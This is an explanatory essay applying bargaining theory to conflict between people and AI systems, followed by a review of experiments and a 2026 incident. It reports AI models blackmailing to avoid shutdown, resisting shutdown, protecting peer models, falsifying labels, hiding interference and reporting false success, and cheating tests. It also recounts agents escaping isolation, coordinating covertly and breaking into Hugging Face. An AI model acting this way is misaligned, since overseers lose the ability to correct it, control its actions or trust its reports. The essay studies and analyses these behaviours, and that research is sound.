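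He thinks the two sides would find it unusually hard to estimate who would win. Developers measure AI capabilities with standardized tests called benchmarks, and nobody knows how to turn a benchmark score into a chance of victory. The fighting might be over information and control of networks, where there is little history to learn from. Some weapons would work on only one side, since a biological weapon does nothing to a computer. AI systems might also make decisions far faster than people can follow.

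An AI system's plans are also hard to discern. Even its developers have limited insight into how it will pursue a goal, and it may behave differently outside the conditions in which they tested it. Generals can count an enemy's tanks and study how it fought in earlier wars, but people in a first conflict with AI would have no earlier one to study.

Two sides can find a contest hard to predict and still agree on the odds. If both know nothing and guess 50%, their uncertainty does not narrow the bargaining range. Goldstein recognises this but gives three reasons to expect disagreement anyway. AI systems and people may analyse the same evidence differently, each side has a reason to bluff, and many people may refuse to believe that an AI system could be anything but a docile tool. Someone who thinks that people are certain to win would offer the AI in the first example no more than 0.15 of the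 pool, when it wants 0.5.

By Fearon's standard, only bluffing explains how fully rational parties could end up fighting. The other two reasons, which involve limits or mistakes in someone's reasoning, could still start a war but call for different remedies. Goldstein recommends better tests of militarily relevant capabilities, research into how AI systems work inside, and war games. These would help people who are merely uninformed more than a government that had already decided no machine could beat it.

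### When neither side can trust a promise

Two sides that agree about the odds may still fight if the odds are about to change. Suppose the AI's chance of winning is 0.3 today and will rise to 0.8 before the sides divide the pool, which they will do only once. The costs of fighting are the same as before. After the rise, the AI can expect 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 from a fight, so people can count on at most 0.3 of the pool. If people fight now, they can expect 0.7 − 0.15 = 0.55, so they have a reason to attack while they are still stronger.

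Both sides would prefer another outcome to a fight today. Fighting now leaves the AI with an expected 0.2, so it would willingly promise people 0.6 of the pool later and keep 0.4. But people know in advance that once the AI's chance of winning has risen to 0.8, it can do better by breaking the promise. This is a commitment problem. Fearon points out that the declining side in such a case fights to avoid the peace it would have to accept later, even if it does not fear an attack.

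The rising side could try to buy patience by giving up its share in the meantime. Fearon works out when this fails, for a pool that yields a benefit in every period. Let *p*₁ be the rising side's chance of winning now and *p*₂ its chance from the next period on. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be the weight of a benefit one period from now relative to the same benefit today, and measure the declining side's cost *b* in units of one period's benefit. The declining side will attack now, even if it could have the whole pool until the shift, whenever

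δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *b*(1 − δ)²

With δ at 0.9, a rise in the AI's chance of winning from 0.3 to 0.8 makes the left side 0.42. Peace would then hold only if people stood to lose at least 42 times what the pool yields in one period by fighting. If the AI's chance rose only to 0.33, the left side would be slightly below zero, and the AI could offer people enough to prevent a fight. Powell finds that such large, rapid shifts underlie several apparently different causes of war.

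Goldstein gives three reasons to expect such shifts with AI. Developers have found that models improve predictably with more data and computing power, so they have an incentive to keep adding both. Some abilities have appeared suddenly instead of improving gradually. AI systems may also help to build better AI systems, which could keep accelerating progress. He compares the result to the Peloponnesian War, which Thucydides attributed to the growth of Athens and Sparta's fear of it.

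The comparison omits that people build AI systems and pay for the computers they run on, whereas Sparta could not decide how fast Athens grew. Goldstein proposes limiting how fast capabilities grow and how far AI systems can improve one another, which would turn a large shift in power into a series of smaller ones. This proposal assumes that the people who fear the shift can restrain those who profit from it.

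Some disputes would be about power itself, such as whether an AI system may improve itself or whether people may keep a switch that turns it off. Goldstein argues that compromise is unusually difficult here, because whichever side gives way becomes weaker in every later negotiation. If people allow a system limited self-improvement, for example, they also accept a limited shift in power. But bargaining works best when shifts in power are limited. People could allow a small improvement and test the system before deciding about the next one, provided that the tests are accurate and each improvement really is small.

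The advantage of a surprise attack creates another commitment problem. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but who would both rather live in peace than have a shoot-out. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other not to attack. In the computing example, suppose the AI would win with probability 0.75 if it struck first and 0.45 if people did. The AI would attack unless it got at least 0.65 of the pool, and people would attack if it got more than 0.6, so no division would keep both sides from attacking.

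Fearon thinks first-strike advantages this large are rare between states and that smaller ones mostly make other problems worse. Large advantages may be more common in conflicts over computers. Someone who learns of an intrusion in advance can change the passwords or disconnect the machine, and an operator who acts first may be able to end the conflict by switching the AI system off.

Peace can also be expensive to maintain. Powell notes that a state may choose to fight if it expects deterring an enemy year after year to cost more than eliminating the threat. Similarly, an operator who distrusts a capable AI system may decide that deleting it is cheaper than monitoring it around the clock indefinitely, even if it has done nothing wrong so far.

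### Limits that both sides recognise

If fighting starts, the two sides still have reasons to limit it. Goldstein treats this as a choice between limited and total war. In his illustration, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. A side should therefore hold back only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same.

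People at war often settle on limits that they never negotiated. The economist Thomas Schelling called such obvious limits focal points. A shoreline is a better place to stop than a line through the middle of an island, because each side can see where it is and knows that the other can see it too. Similarly, the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons is easy to recognise. An army that spares enemy civilians can also hope that the enemy will spare its own.

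Goldstein argues that many of these focal points would be missing in a conflict with AI. AI systems may have no civilians, since any copy could join the fighting, and no cities or territory that people could offer to leave alone. Their data centres may be in human cities, where bombing them would kill people. Distance weakens armies far from home but affects software much less. Retaliating in kind is hard when the attacker has nothing equivalent to what it destroyed.

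He suggests creating the missing symmetries. People could keep civilian and military AI systems clearly separate, give AI systems a territory of their own, such as Antarctica, or publish a list that pairs each human city with a cluster of computers. The last idea comes from the physicist Leo Szilard's proposals for the nuclear age. Such a list would protect a city only if the AI system cared about losing the matching computers, and a system with copies elsewhere might not.

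Fearon doubts that this kind of problem causes wars between states, because he finds it far-fetched that two parties who both want restraint would fail to coordinate when they can simply talk. Talking could also help people and AI systems agree, for instance, that hospital networks are off limits and that people will not delete stored copies of the AI system. But an agreement like this needs both clear terms and a way for each side to tell whether the other has broken them. In a computer network, it can take months to find an intrusion and longer to find out who was behind it.

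### Who would be making the deal?

The bargaining model has two parties, each with one set of preferences and one decision to make. Fearon admits that "rational unitary-actor explanations" would be a more accurate name for his subject. Powell describes conflicts between factions inside a state that would not happen if the state acted as one.

The human side is made up of many parties with different interests. A developer might promise an AI system never to delete its parameters, then go bankrupt or receive a court order to delete them. Goldstein worries that political leaders might start a conflict with AI as a diversion, since machines would be a convenient scapegoat for lost jobs. A leader who gains votes from a conflict while other people suffer the damage may reject a deal that would benefit the country.

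It is less clear whether copies of an AI system would act as one party. Copies of the same model have the same parameters, so each can predict fairly well what the others would do. Whether they want the same thing depends on what kind of goal they have. As Bostrom noted, an agent may not mind which copy survives if they all have the same goal. But if each copy wants to keep itself running, they are rivals for the same server. Copies working for different companies also have different instructions and information.

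A reader of Goldstein's online introduction to the paper objected that a unified human party facing a unified AI party seems unlikely. Goldstein replied that the argument needs only one AI system, or several acting together, with enough power to compete with human states. The full paper describes how such a group might form. AI systems could start by striking against companies that use their labour, then pool money through cryptocurrency, vote online, and eventually tax and police one another. They could also fight without a government, as guerrillas do.

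This answers the objection as far as fighting is concerned, but a deal requires more unity. Any band of guerrillas can start a conflict, while a ceasefire holds only if someone can make all the bands respect it. Goldstein suggests, among other things, building AI systems with very different designs so that they find it hard to coordinate against people. That would make a large war less likely, but it would also make a settlement covering every system harder to reach.

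Another commenter objected that nobody can negotiate with a hurricane or an asteroid. Unlike hurricanes, AI systems respond to offers and threats, at least while someone is talking to them. But only an agent with a lasting aim can keep a bargain, so the model is little help in understanding a system that breaks into a server halfway through a test, when nobody has offered it anything.

### Does the law already make trade the better choice?

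Matthew Barnett, of the AI start-up Mechanize, has used the bargaining model to argue that AI systems will probably compromise with people even if they do not share human values. In an online discussion of Leonard Dung's *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI*, he pointed out that economists often model strangers, companies and countries as caring nothing for one another, yet these models rarely predict that war will be the norm. Peace depends on what the parties would lose by fighting and gain by trading. In Barnett's view, an AI system whose goal was to acquire paperclips would usually do better to get rich legally and buy them than to fight everyone who benefits from the legal system, including other AI systems.

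Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital money, replied that small departures from the simplest model are enough to cause war. Dai imagined an AI faction that puts its chance of winning at 99%, while people put their own at 50%. With the war losses assumed above, the AI would demand at least 0.89 of the pool and people would offer at most 0.65. Dai thought distrust was an even more likely cause of war. People who agreed to peace could not be sure that a stronger AI faction wouldn't take everything from them later. By then people might consume a lot and produce very little, and Dai noted that societies have often taken property from such groups, as communist governments did from landlords.

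Barnett answered that people are already irrational but most live in peace, so it is unclear why making one side more rational should lead to more war. Dai replied that people can judge their chances in wars with one another from a long record, but have no record of wars with AI. Dai's argument is stronger here, because the model depends on both sides judging the odds alike, and they come to do so mainly through experience. Barnett is right that peace does not require shared values, but it does require promises that people can rely on. In making the comparison with companies, Barnett takes for granted the courts that make companies keep their promises.

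Even a successful bargain could leave people with very little. If the AI had a 98% chance of winning and fighting would use up resources equal to 1% of the pool on its side, it would insist on at least 97%, and people could get at most 3%. They would still prefer this to fighting and probably losing everything. Barnett's argument is a reason to expect less violence, but the share people keep depends on how much they could damage the AI or how much they have to offer it.

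Existing law also gives an AI system little stake in peace. In *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), an episode of the AI research podcast AXRP, the law professor Peter Salib considers an AI system that has its own goals but is legally the property of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. The system cannot own what it earns or sue anyone who breaks a contract with it, and its owner can shut it down at any time. Salib argues that each side's best strategy may then be to turn on the other. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein conclude that existing legal institutions are unprepared for such systems, and they propose giving AI systems contract and property rights as a remedy.

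In the model, current law gives the AI a share of zero. This keeps the peace as long as the AI's chance of winning is no greater than its cost of fighting. With a cost of 0.1, a system with a 5% chance of winning would lose by attacking, even if people gave it nothing. A system with a 60% chance would gain by attacking unless it received at least half the pool. Peace under current law therefore depends on AI systems being too weak to gain from conflict, rather than on trade being attractive to them. Barnett recommends giving AI systems legal rights so that they have less reason to revolt, so his forecast depends partly on changes that legislators have not yet made.

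Courts can solve commitment problems between two companies because they are independent of both. In a conflict between people and AI systems, the courts, the police and the legislature all belong to the human side. An AI system would have to trust future legislatures not to take back what it had been given, and people would have to trust a stronger AI system to keep obeying the courts.

### Would more capable AI systems bargain better?

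Very capable AI systems might be able to make promises that people cannot. One system could let another inspect a copy of it, or two systems could jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation that works on preventing conflict between AI systems, has studied whether such abilities would be enough to prevent it. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton adds a third cause of costly conflict to Fearon's two. Even parties that can share information and make binding commitments may fail to coordinate, because each must choose its commitments before it knows the other's.

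DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) describes how this could happen between two AI agents, Alice and Bob. In the first phase, each agent can commit to a program that will bargain for it. For example, Alice's program might demand everything if it can prove that Bob's program would give in, and otherwise accept no less than half. In the second phase, each agent knows the other's program, and the programs exchange demands. If the demands are compatible, the agents divide the resource. If not, each agent does what it has committed to do when bargaining fails, which may mean fighting.

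The problem arises before the programs meet, because each agent has a reason to commit early to a high demand so that the other has to adapt. Each may also refuse to look at the other's commitments, to show that it cannot be influenced. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026) gives an example in which two AI systems each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource, and each needs time to verify what the other has done. By the time they find out, they have locked in demands that add up to 120%, and they end up in conflict because both reliably keep their commitments.

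For this reason, the 2026 model does not assume that the agents reach a Nash equilibrium, where each side's strategy is the best response to the other's actual strategy. It assumes that all commitments are credible and that neither side has private information, and it leaves out the choices of human developers. It therefore applies more directly to conflicts among AI systems than to conflicts with people. An AI system cannot inspect a government the way people can examine an AI system's parameters, even if they understand them poorly, and it cannot stop voters from electing a new government.

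The Center proposes making failed bargaining less destructive without changing what either side demands. Two AI systems could agree in advance that if they cannot reach a deal, they will simulate a war and abide by the result. In the first computing example, the AI would still have a 0.6 probability of winning the pool, but neither side would suffer the losses of a real fight. According to a summary of *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, a 2024 paper by DiGiovanni and colleagues, agents who are transparent enough to each other have individual reasons to adopt strategies that prevent catastrophic failures. But the loser of a simulated war has to give up something it could still fight for, so the method works only if both sides can bind themselves to the result. DiGiovanni also warns that early AI systems, or the people in charge of them, might make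 hasty commitments that rule out such arrangements.

Some AI systems might not want a deal. Clifton considers it unlikely that conflict would cost an agent nothing, but notes that training could make agents spiteful. If developers reward an agent for beating its rivals rather than for doing well, it gains as much from harming a rival as from improving its own result. Spite narrows the bargaining range because it offsets the cost of fighting. In the first example, if the AI valued the harm to people at 0.25, its cost of 0.1 would become a gain of 0.15. This would cancel people's cost, leaving no deal that both sides would prefer to a fight.

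Clifton suggests that early AI systems may be able to start destructive conflicts before they can redesign themselves, examine their opponents or make promises that others can verify. They would then be little better than people at avoiding war. Current agents seem to be developing in this order. Models were able to break into Hugging Face's servers, but if one of them promised not to do it again, nobody could reliably check whether it meant it.

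## Do AI models act against their operators in experiments?

Asking a model whether it would behave well gives poor evidence of what it would do if its owner tried to replace it. Researchers therefore build situations in which a model has a reason to work against the organisation running it and the means to do so, and count how often it does. Most of these situations are simulated, and researchers can change one detail at a time to see its effect. These experiments can show that a given model tends to act in a certain way under stated conditions, but not how often those conditions arise in ordinary use. A single scenario is also weak evidence that a model has a lasting aim.

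### Blackmail at a fictional company

The best-known experiment is Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025), which gave models access to the emails of a fictional company. Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude 4 could learn from these emails that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at 5 pm. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Fortune (2025) reported blackmail rates of 96% for Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1.

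In a more extreme version, an executive was trapped in a room running out of oxygen. Models often failed to report the emergency, according to *I must delete the evidence* (2026), a paper on agents that cover up crimes. Anthropic's researchers themselves called this scenario "highly improbable".

In another version of the experiment, the model had no assigned goal and its replacement would have the same priorities, so it had nothing to protect except its own position. Most models still resorted to blackmail. Some wrote that self-preservation was critical, while others doubted that the replacement would share their priorities.

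In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) at the UK's AI Security Institute say they think experiments like this one resemble the search for ape language in the 1960s and 1970s. A chimpanzee called Washoe caused excitement when she saw a swan and signed "water bird". The psychologist Herb Terrace later reviewed recordings of another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had unknowingly prompted the right signs. The blackmail scenario may have prompted models in a similar way, because it put them under strong pressure and closed off other ways to reach the goal. Summerfield and colleagues also compare the models to an actor playing a gangster, whose violence on stage doesn't show how the actor behaves at home.

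Their complaint about reliance on anecdotes applies less to an experiment that reports rates and varies the conditions. The complaint about contrived scenarios is harder to answer, since 96% is the rate in a story that researchers wrote to make blackmail tempting. A Google DeepMind study of March 2026 supports this second complaint. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the study traced much of the scheming in earlier tests to prompts that stressed how important the model's goal was. Scheming and sabotage fell to almost nothing without such language, which businesses almost never use. This is hard to reconcile with the version of Anthropic's test that had no assigned goal. The models or other details of the prompts may explain the difference.

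Anthropic's explanation also involves role-play. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, found that Claude 4's safety training consisted mostly of chat conversations and included almost nothing about agents using tools. When given the fictional emails, the model fell back on its pre-training and continued the prompt as if it were the opening of a dramatic story about an AI. In a related test, Claude behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a different name. This explanation does not make blackmail less dangerous, because an agent playing a villain can send real threats if it has access to a real email account.

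### What has changed since 2025

Kutasov and colleagues tried to remove the behaviour by training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant resisted a very similar temptation. The average rate of harmful behaviour across three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of examples, in which a person faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice, worked at least as well.

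Newer models do far better on the original test. According to The Jerusalem Post, Anthropic reports that its models have not blackmailed anyone in testing since Claude Haiku 4.5. In *Narration-of-Thought*, Cooper and Velásquez (2026) ran the original scenarios on newer models while studying a prompt meant to improve ethical reasoning. The models took so few harmful actions, with or without the prompt, that the researchers could not tell whether it helped.

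However, a good score can be misleading. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios similar to the test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. In unfamiliar situations it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. Models may also behave well because they recognise the test. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7% when researchers suppressed its internal representations of being evaluated. That is still far below the rates of 2025, so test recognition probably does not explain the whole improvement.

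Lynch and colleagues also looked for new failures in 14 recent models. In one scenario, the model works as a research agent at an AI company and objects to an experiment that would remove a model's ability to withdraw consent, but the project leader overrules the objection. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid this from the team in 11. In one run, it made sure the experiment would have no effect, reported success, and admitted what it had done only when asked directly. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, hid an action once. The other ten models in this scenario hid nothing in 200 runs, but each sometimes blocked or altered the work without permission and then told the team.

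These figures can't be used to rank the models, because the researchers were looking for failures and refined the scenario mainly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Another model might have a weakness they never found. Gemini wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test. It hid its interference in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, which is too small a difference to tell whether the suspicion affected its behavior.

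In the new scenarios, models often act because of a moral objection rather than a threat to their survival. In another of these scenarios, a founder who is closing his start-up wants to hide a $35,000 payment to himself from investors. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 tampered with company records for him in 13 of 20 runs, but in one run it wrote to warn the investors after he had told it to stop. An agent that overrides its operator on ethical grounds could harm an institution if it misjudges the facts, though many readers will sympathise with the warning in this case.

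### Refusing to shut down

Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, tested what happens when a shutdown interrupts a task. Thorstad describes the study, by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, as the most comprehensive of its kind. Thirteen models had to answer a list of maths questions, running a command to fetch each new one. Partway through, the model received a notice that running the command again would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later questions. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

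The wording of the instructions greatly affected how often the models resisted shutdown. When the researchers told the models to comply with shutdown requests, resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when the researchers added that the models should comply even if this interfered with their task. It dropped to 2% only when the instruction said that shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction".

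Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that the models had resisted shutdown because they were confused about which instruction to prioritise. When the researchers told three models that shutdown took priority and explained how to comply, all three complied every time, even when told that a newer model would replace them. In another test, the researchers requested the shutdown only after the maths was finished, and again no model resisted. A model with a strong survival drive should have resisted in both cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning also suggested that it sometimes mistook the shutdown notice for part of the puzzle.

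Summerfield and colleagues make a similar point with a harmless example. If someone tells a model to recommend one dessert but also tells it that another is better, the model may waver between the two, and nobody would call this a danger to humanity. They argue that a model told both to finish its work and to shut down is in the same position, and that its behaviour sounds menacing only because of the experiment's cover story.

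Unclear instructions explain much of this behaviour, but a model that avoids shutdown to finish its maths is still behaving as Omohundro predicted. The DeepMind result matters more for the remedy. If a model's reason to resist comes from the user's instructions, another instruction can take priority over it. The operator still has to foresee the conflict and describe it clearly, and a fairly plain instruction was not enough with Grok 4.

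A newer study, *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), used more ordinary work. The researchers inserted shutdown requests into recordings of coding tasks, using six wordings and ten points in each recording, and measured how seven models responded across 63,000 tests. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from the authorised operator. They failed to stop in 0.8% and 3.6% of tests on two sets of benchmark tasks, and in 1.4% of tests based on real developers' sessions.

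Without the signature check, most models were much less likely to stop. Biyani and colleagues also hid false shutdown requests in files that the models read during their work, where the right response was to carry on. The results for Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out on a command line, show how the two kinds of error can pull against each other:

| Model | Did not stop, signature check available | Did not stop, no check | Stopped for a false request, no check |
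|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Claude Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of the unsigned requests to stop but stopped every time when it could check who had sent them. Its refusals therefore look more like caution about impostors than resistance to its operator. In the Terminal-Bench tests with a signature check, doubt about the sender was the most common reason that models gave for carrying on. But doubt cannot explain every case, because about 61% of the failures to stop in the developers' sessions came after the check had confirmed that the request was genuine. Some models put the task first or continued in order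 to finish work that was nearly done. When it was told to stop because its budget was almost spent, Kimi K3 wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

The developers' sessions are probably the best guide to ordinary behaviour. Two other AI models judged these tests about as likely to be evaluations as transcripts from real use, but easily recognised the benchmark tasks as tests. In these sessions, four of the seven models stopped every time, and the worst, Qwen, failed to stop in 6.1% of tests. However, the study measures only how a model responds once it is asked to stop, so a model that would manipulate its operator into never asking would get a perfect score. The models' goals were also all assigned, so the results are weak evidence of how a model would behave with an unintended goal from training.

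### Protecting other models

In 2026, researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz tested whether AI models would protect one another, a behaviour they call peer-preservation. In the set-up Kahn describes, a model at a fictional company has to grade another model's work or manage the files that hold the other model's parameters. If it does the job faithfully, the other model will be shut down. The prompt contains no instruction to prevent this.

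All seven models tested protected another model from being shut down in some trials. They inflated its scores, disabled the shutdown mechanism or copied its parameters to another server. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials when it had worked well with the other model, and Gemini 3 Pro copied the parameters in up to 97%. Claude Haiku 4.5 instead objected openly and refused to do work that would lead to the shutdown. The models also protected models they had worked badly with, but less often.

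Another model's presence also affected self-preservation. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31% of trials when another model was present and in 1% when it was alone. This comparison is more informative than a high rate in a single scenario because it identifies a condition that changes the behaviour.

DeepMind's explanation does not fit these results well, since the prompts did not stress the importance of any goal. Role-play might still explain them, because the models learned about their relationship with the other model from documents in the simulation, and a history of friendly cooperation could lead them to act out a story about loyalty. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Kahn that her team did not know why the models behaved this way. Possible explanations include role-play, patterns in the training data, an overly broad idea of harm learned in safety training,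 and a real motive to preserve other models. The team had not yet tested whether models would do as much to save a human employee from being fired. If the models did, their behaviour would look more like a general reluctance to do harm than solidarity among AI systems.

Lynch and colleagues found a related behaviour in a more tightly controlled experiment. They asked models to judge transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an operator's instruction on ethical grounds, such as an order to help with mass surveillance. The correct label was "non-compliant". When told that developers would use this label to train such refusals out of future models, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of cases. When told instead that developers would train against behaviour labelled "compliant", it gave the wrong label in 16.7% of cases. For Claude Opus 4.8, the error rate fell from 74.4%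 to 3.3%. The transcripts and correct answers were the same in both conditions, so ordinary mistakes cannot explain the difference.

A stricter definition of the labels reduced Mythos Preview's error rate to 6.7%, mostly because the model declined to give a label. Models from other companies made far fewer of these errors, but the researchers had chosen transcripts about values that Claude models tend to defend. The result is more direct evidence about lasting aims than the blackmail test, because the judges were acting on a preference about how future models would behave. Anthropic had trained those values into the models, but it did not approve of falsifying labels to preserve them. The experiment does not show whether the judges would pursue that preference if nobody had presented them with the choice.

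### Cheating that spreads

Most of these studies test one model at a time, although companies increasingly use groups of agents that build on one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on such groups, with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Vaid fixed the methods and predictions before running each experiment, which answers one of the complaints about earlier research on scheming.

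Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade agents from bypassing the tests and told them to report any task they could not complete. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' submissions and whether an automatic check had accepted them. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

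Those figures come from OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna, which Vaid used in most of the experiments. A single accepted cheat also raised the rate from 9% to 86% in GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% in GPT-5.6-terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. OpenAI made the other five models tested, so the study does not show how common such resistance is among other developers' models.

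An accepted cheat may act as permission, or it may show the other agents a method that works. Vaid's comparisons suggest that both matter. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%, which is consistent with permission playing a role. But in another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated anyway.

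Even in the first round, when the shared record was still empty and team members had no bad example to follow, 33% of them cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions, which said that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. When agents working alone received the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated.

Vaid planted one cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents to test how far cheating would spread. Each agent saw the work of six neighbours, without labels showing whether the system had accepted it. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds when the honest agents stayed silent. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for other agents. Warnings from honest agents kept the final share at 12%. In smaller teams, however, warnings were much less effective once the system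 had accepted the cheat, and 82% of agents still cheated after receiving one.

These results bear on the worry that groups of agents could form aims nobody set. Nobody told the agents to pass the faulty test by any means, and their instructions prohibited cheating. A developer who tested each agent alone would have seen little cheating, but it became normal in the group. However, the agents were copying one another, which is much simpler than coordinating. Each agent could pass its own test by cheating, without having to keep an agreement or give up anything for the others.

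The practice also depended strongly on what the agents could see. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated on a new problem in 70% of cases if they continued in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference almost disappeared (39% against 32%). In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. The agents showed no sign of a lasting aim to cheat, but a shared record can preserve a bad example after the agent that set it has finished. Agents in ordinary use often share a code repository or memory for months without anyone clearing it between tasks.

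## What happened when AI agents broke into real systems in 2026?

In May 2026 an AI agent in training at OpenAI left a note in an internal store of software packages, asking other agents for a file it could not find. OpenAI had set up these agents to work alone, but they all fetched software from the same store, so they could read notes left by earlier agents. By July, agents were using such notes to organise an attack on Hugging Face that no human had asked for.

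Two detailed accounts of the attack came out on 26 August 2026. OpenAI published *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, and Hjalmar Wijk, Ajeya Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that tests what AI agents can do, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

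### From a note to an attack

During May and June, agents in several training runs found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who later handled the problem did not realise what it meant. On 4 July the agents used the package store so heavily that it crashed. Engineers closed one security hole and rebuilt the store, which happened to erase the messages. OpenAI then resumed testing. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such warnings.

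OpenAI then launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises. Each exercise requires an agent to use one specified flaw in a program to retrieve secret data called a flag. The instructions said that any other approach would fail. But ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the exercises are impossible to solve as intended, because it is hard to tell in advance whether a flaw can be exploited. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the exercises, and these made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed during the attack.

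On 8 July one agent worked out that its exercise was impossible, because the program threw away the output that the flaw affected. The agent left a message asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents that took part in the attack were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

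Within hours, the agents found a way to produce the flag for any exercise without solving it. They did not submit these flags, because they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. A new agent with a large budget took over the first agent's notes and handed out hundreds of assignments, most of them aimed at fooling the scorer. While doing this work, agents bypassed the controls meant to isolate them and falsified some records of their actions.

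Some agents thought Hugging Face might hold records of earlier attempts at such exercises, with clues about the scoring. On 10 July one of them found working Hugging Face passwords exposed on the internet. By the following afternoon the agents were running their own commands on the company's servers. More than 90% of the 533 agents then active on the message board soon joined in, and about 700 took part overall. They obtained some private data and access to the company's messaging system.

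Early on 12 July, many agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment, probably because an outside process ended their runs. The attack had already faded by the time Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July. Other agents turned back to OpenAI's own network, and by 19 July they had full control of one of its research clusters. A security alert that day led OpenAI to the agents, and the next day the company connected them to the Hugging Face break-in.

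None of this improved the agents' results. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an agent got its flag, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the flags from the first night.

### What were the agents after?

Wijk and colleagues used AI systems to classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Most agents had more than one:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
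|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or getting its code | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Getting shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| Looking around in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Carrying out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Getting the program they had to attack reset | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Around 60% of the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer, and roughly 30% were mainly looking for solutions or other agents' records. OpenAI gives more weight to the search for solutions. An agent that steals a solution may still be trying to complete the exercise, though dishonestly, while one that already has the right answer and spends days studying the scorer is trying to get a good score. The search for solutions is a poor explanation of why most of the agents carried on, because OpenAI says they had the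 correct flag.

The 66 agents that wanted infrastructure or passwords came closest to the resource-seeking that Omohundro and Bostrom predicted. Many agents had no clear idea how access to Hugging Face would help them. The agent that first ran commands on the company's servers reasoned that earlier records might contain something new, and that it had plenty of budget left to help others. This is a modest form of instrumental convergence, because the agents valued access partly for uses they had not yet thought of. But they wanted it for a test that would soon end, and the investigators describe no agent that gathered resources for its own survival.

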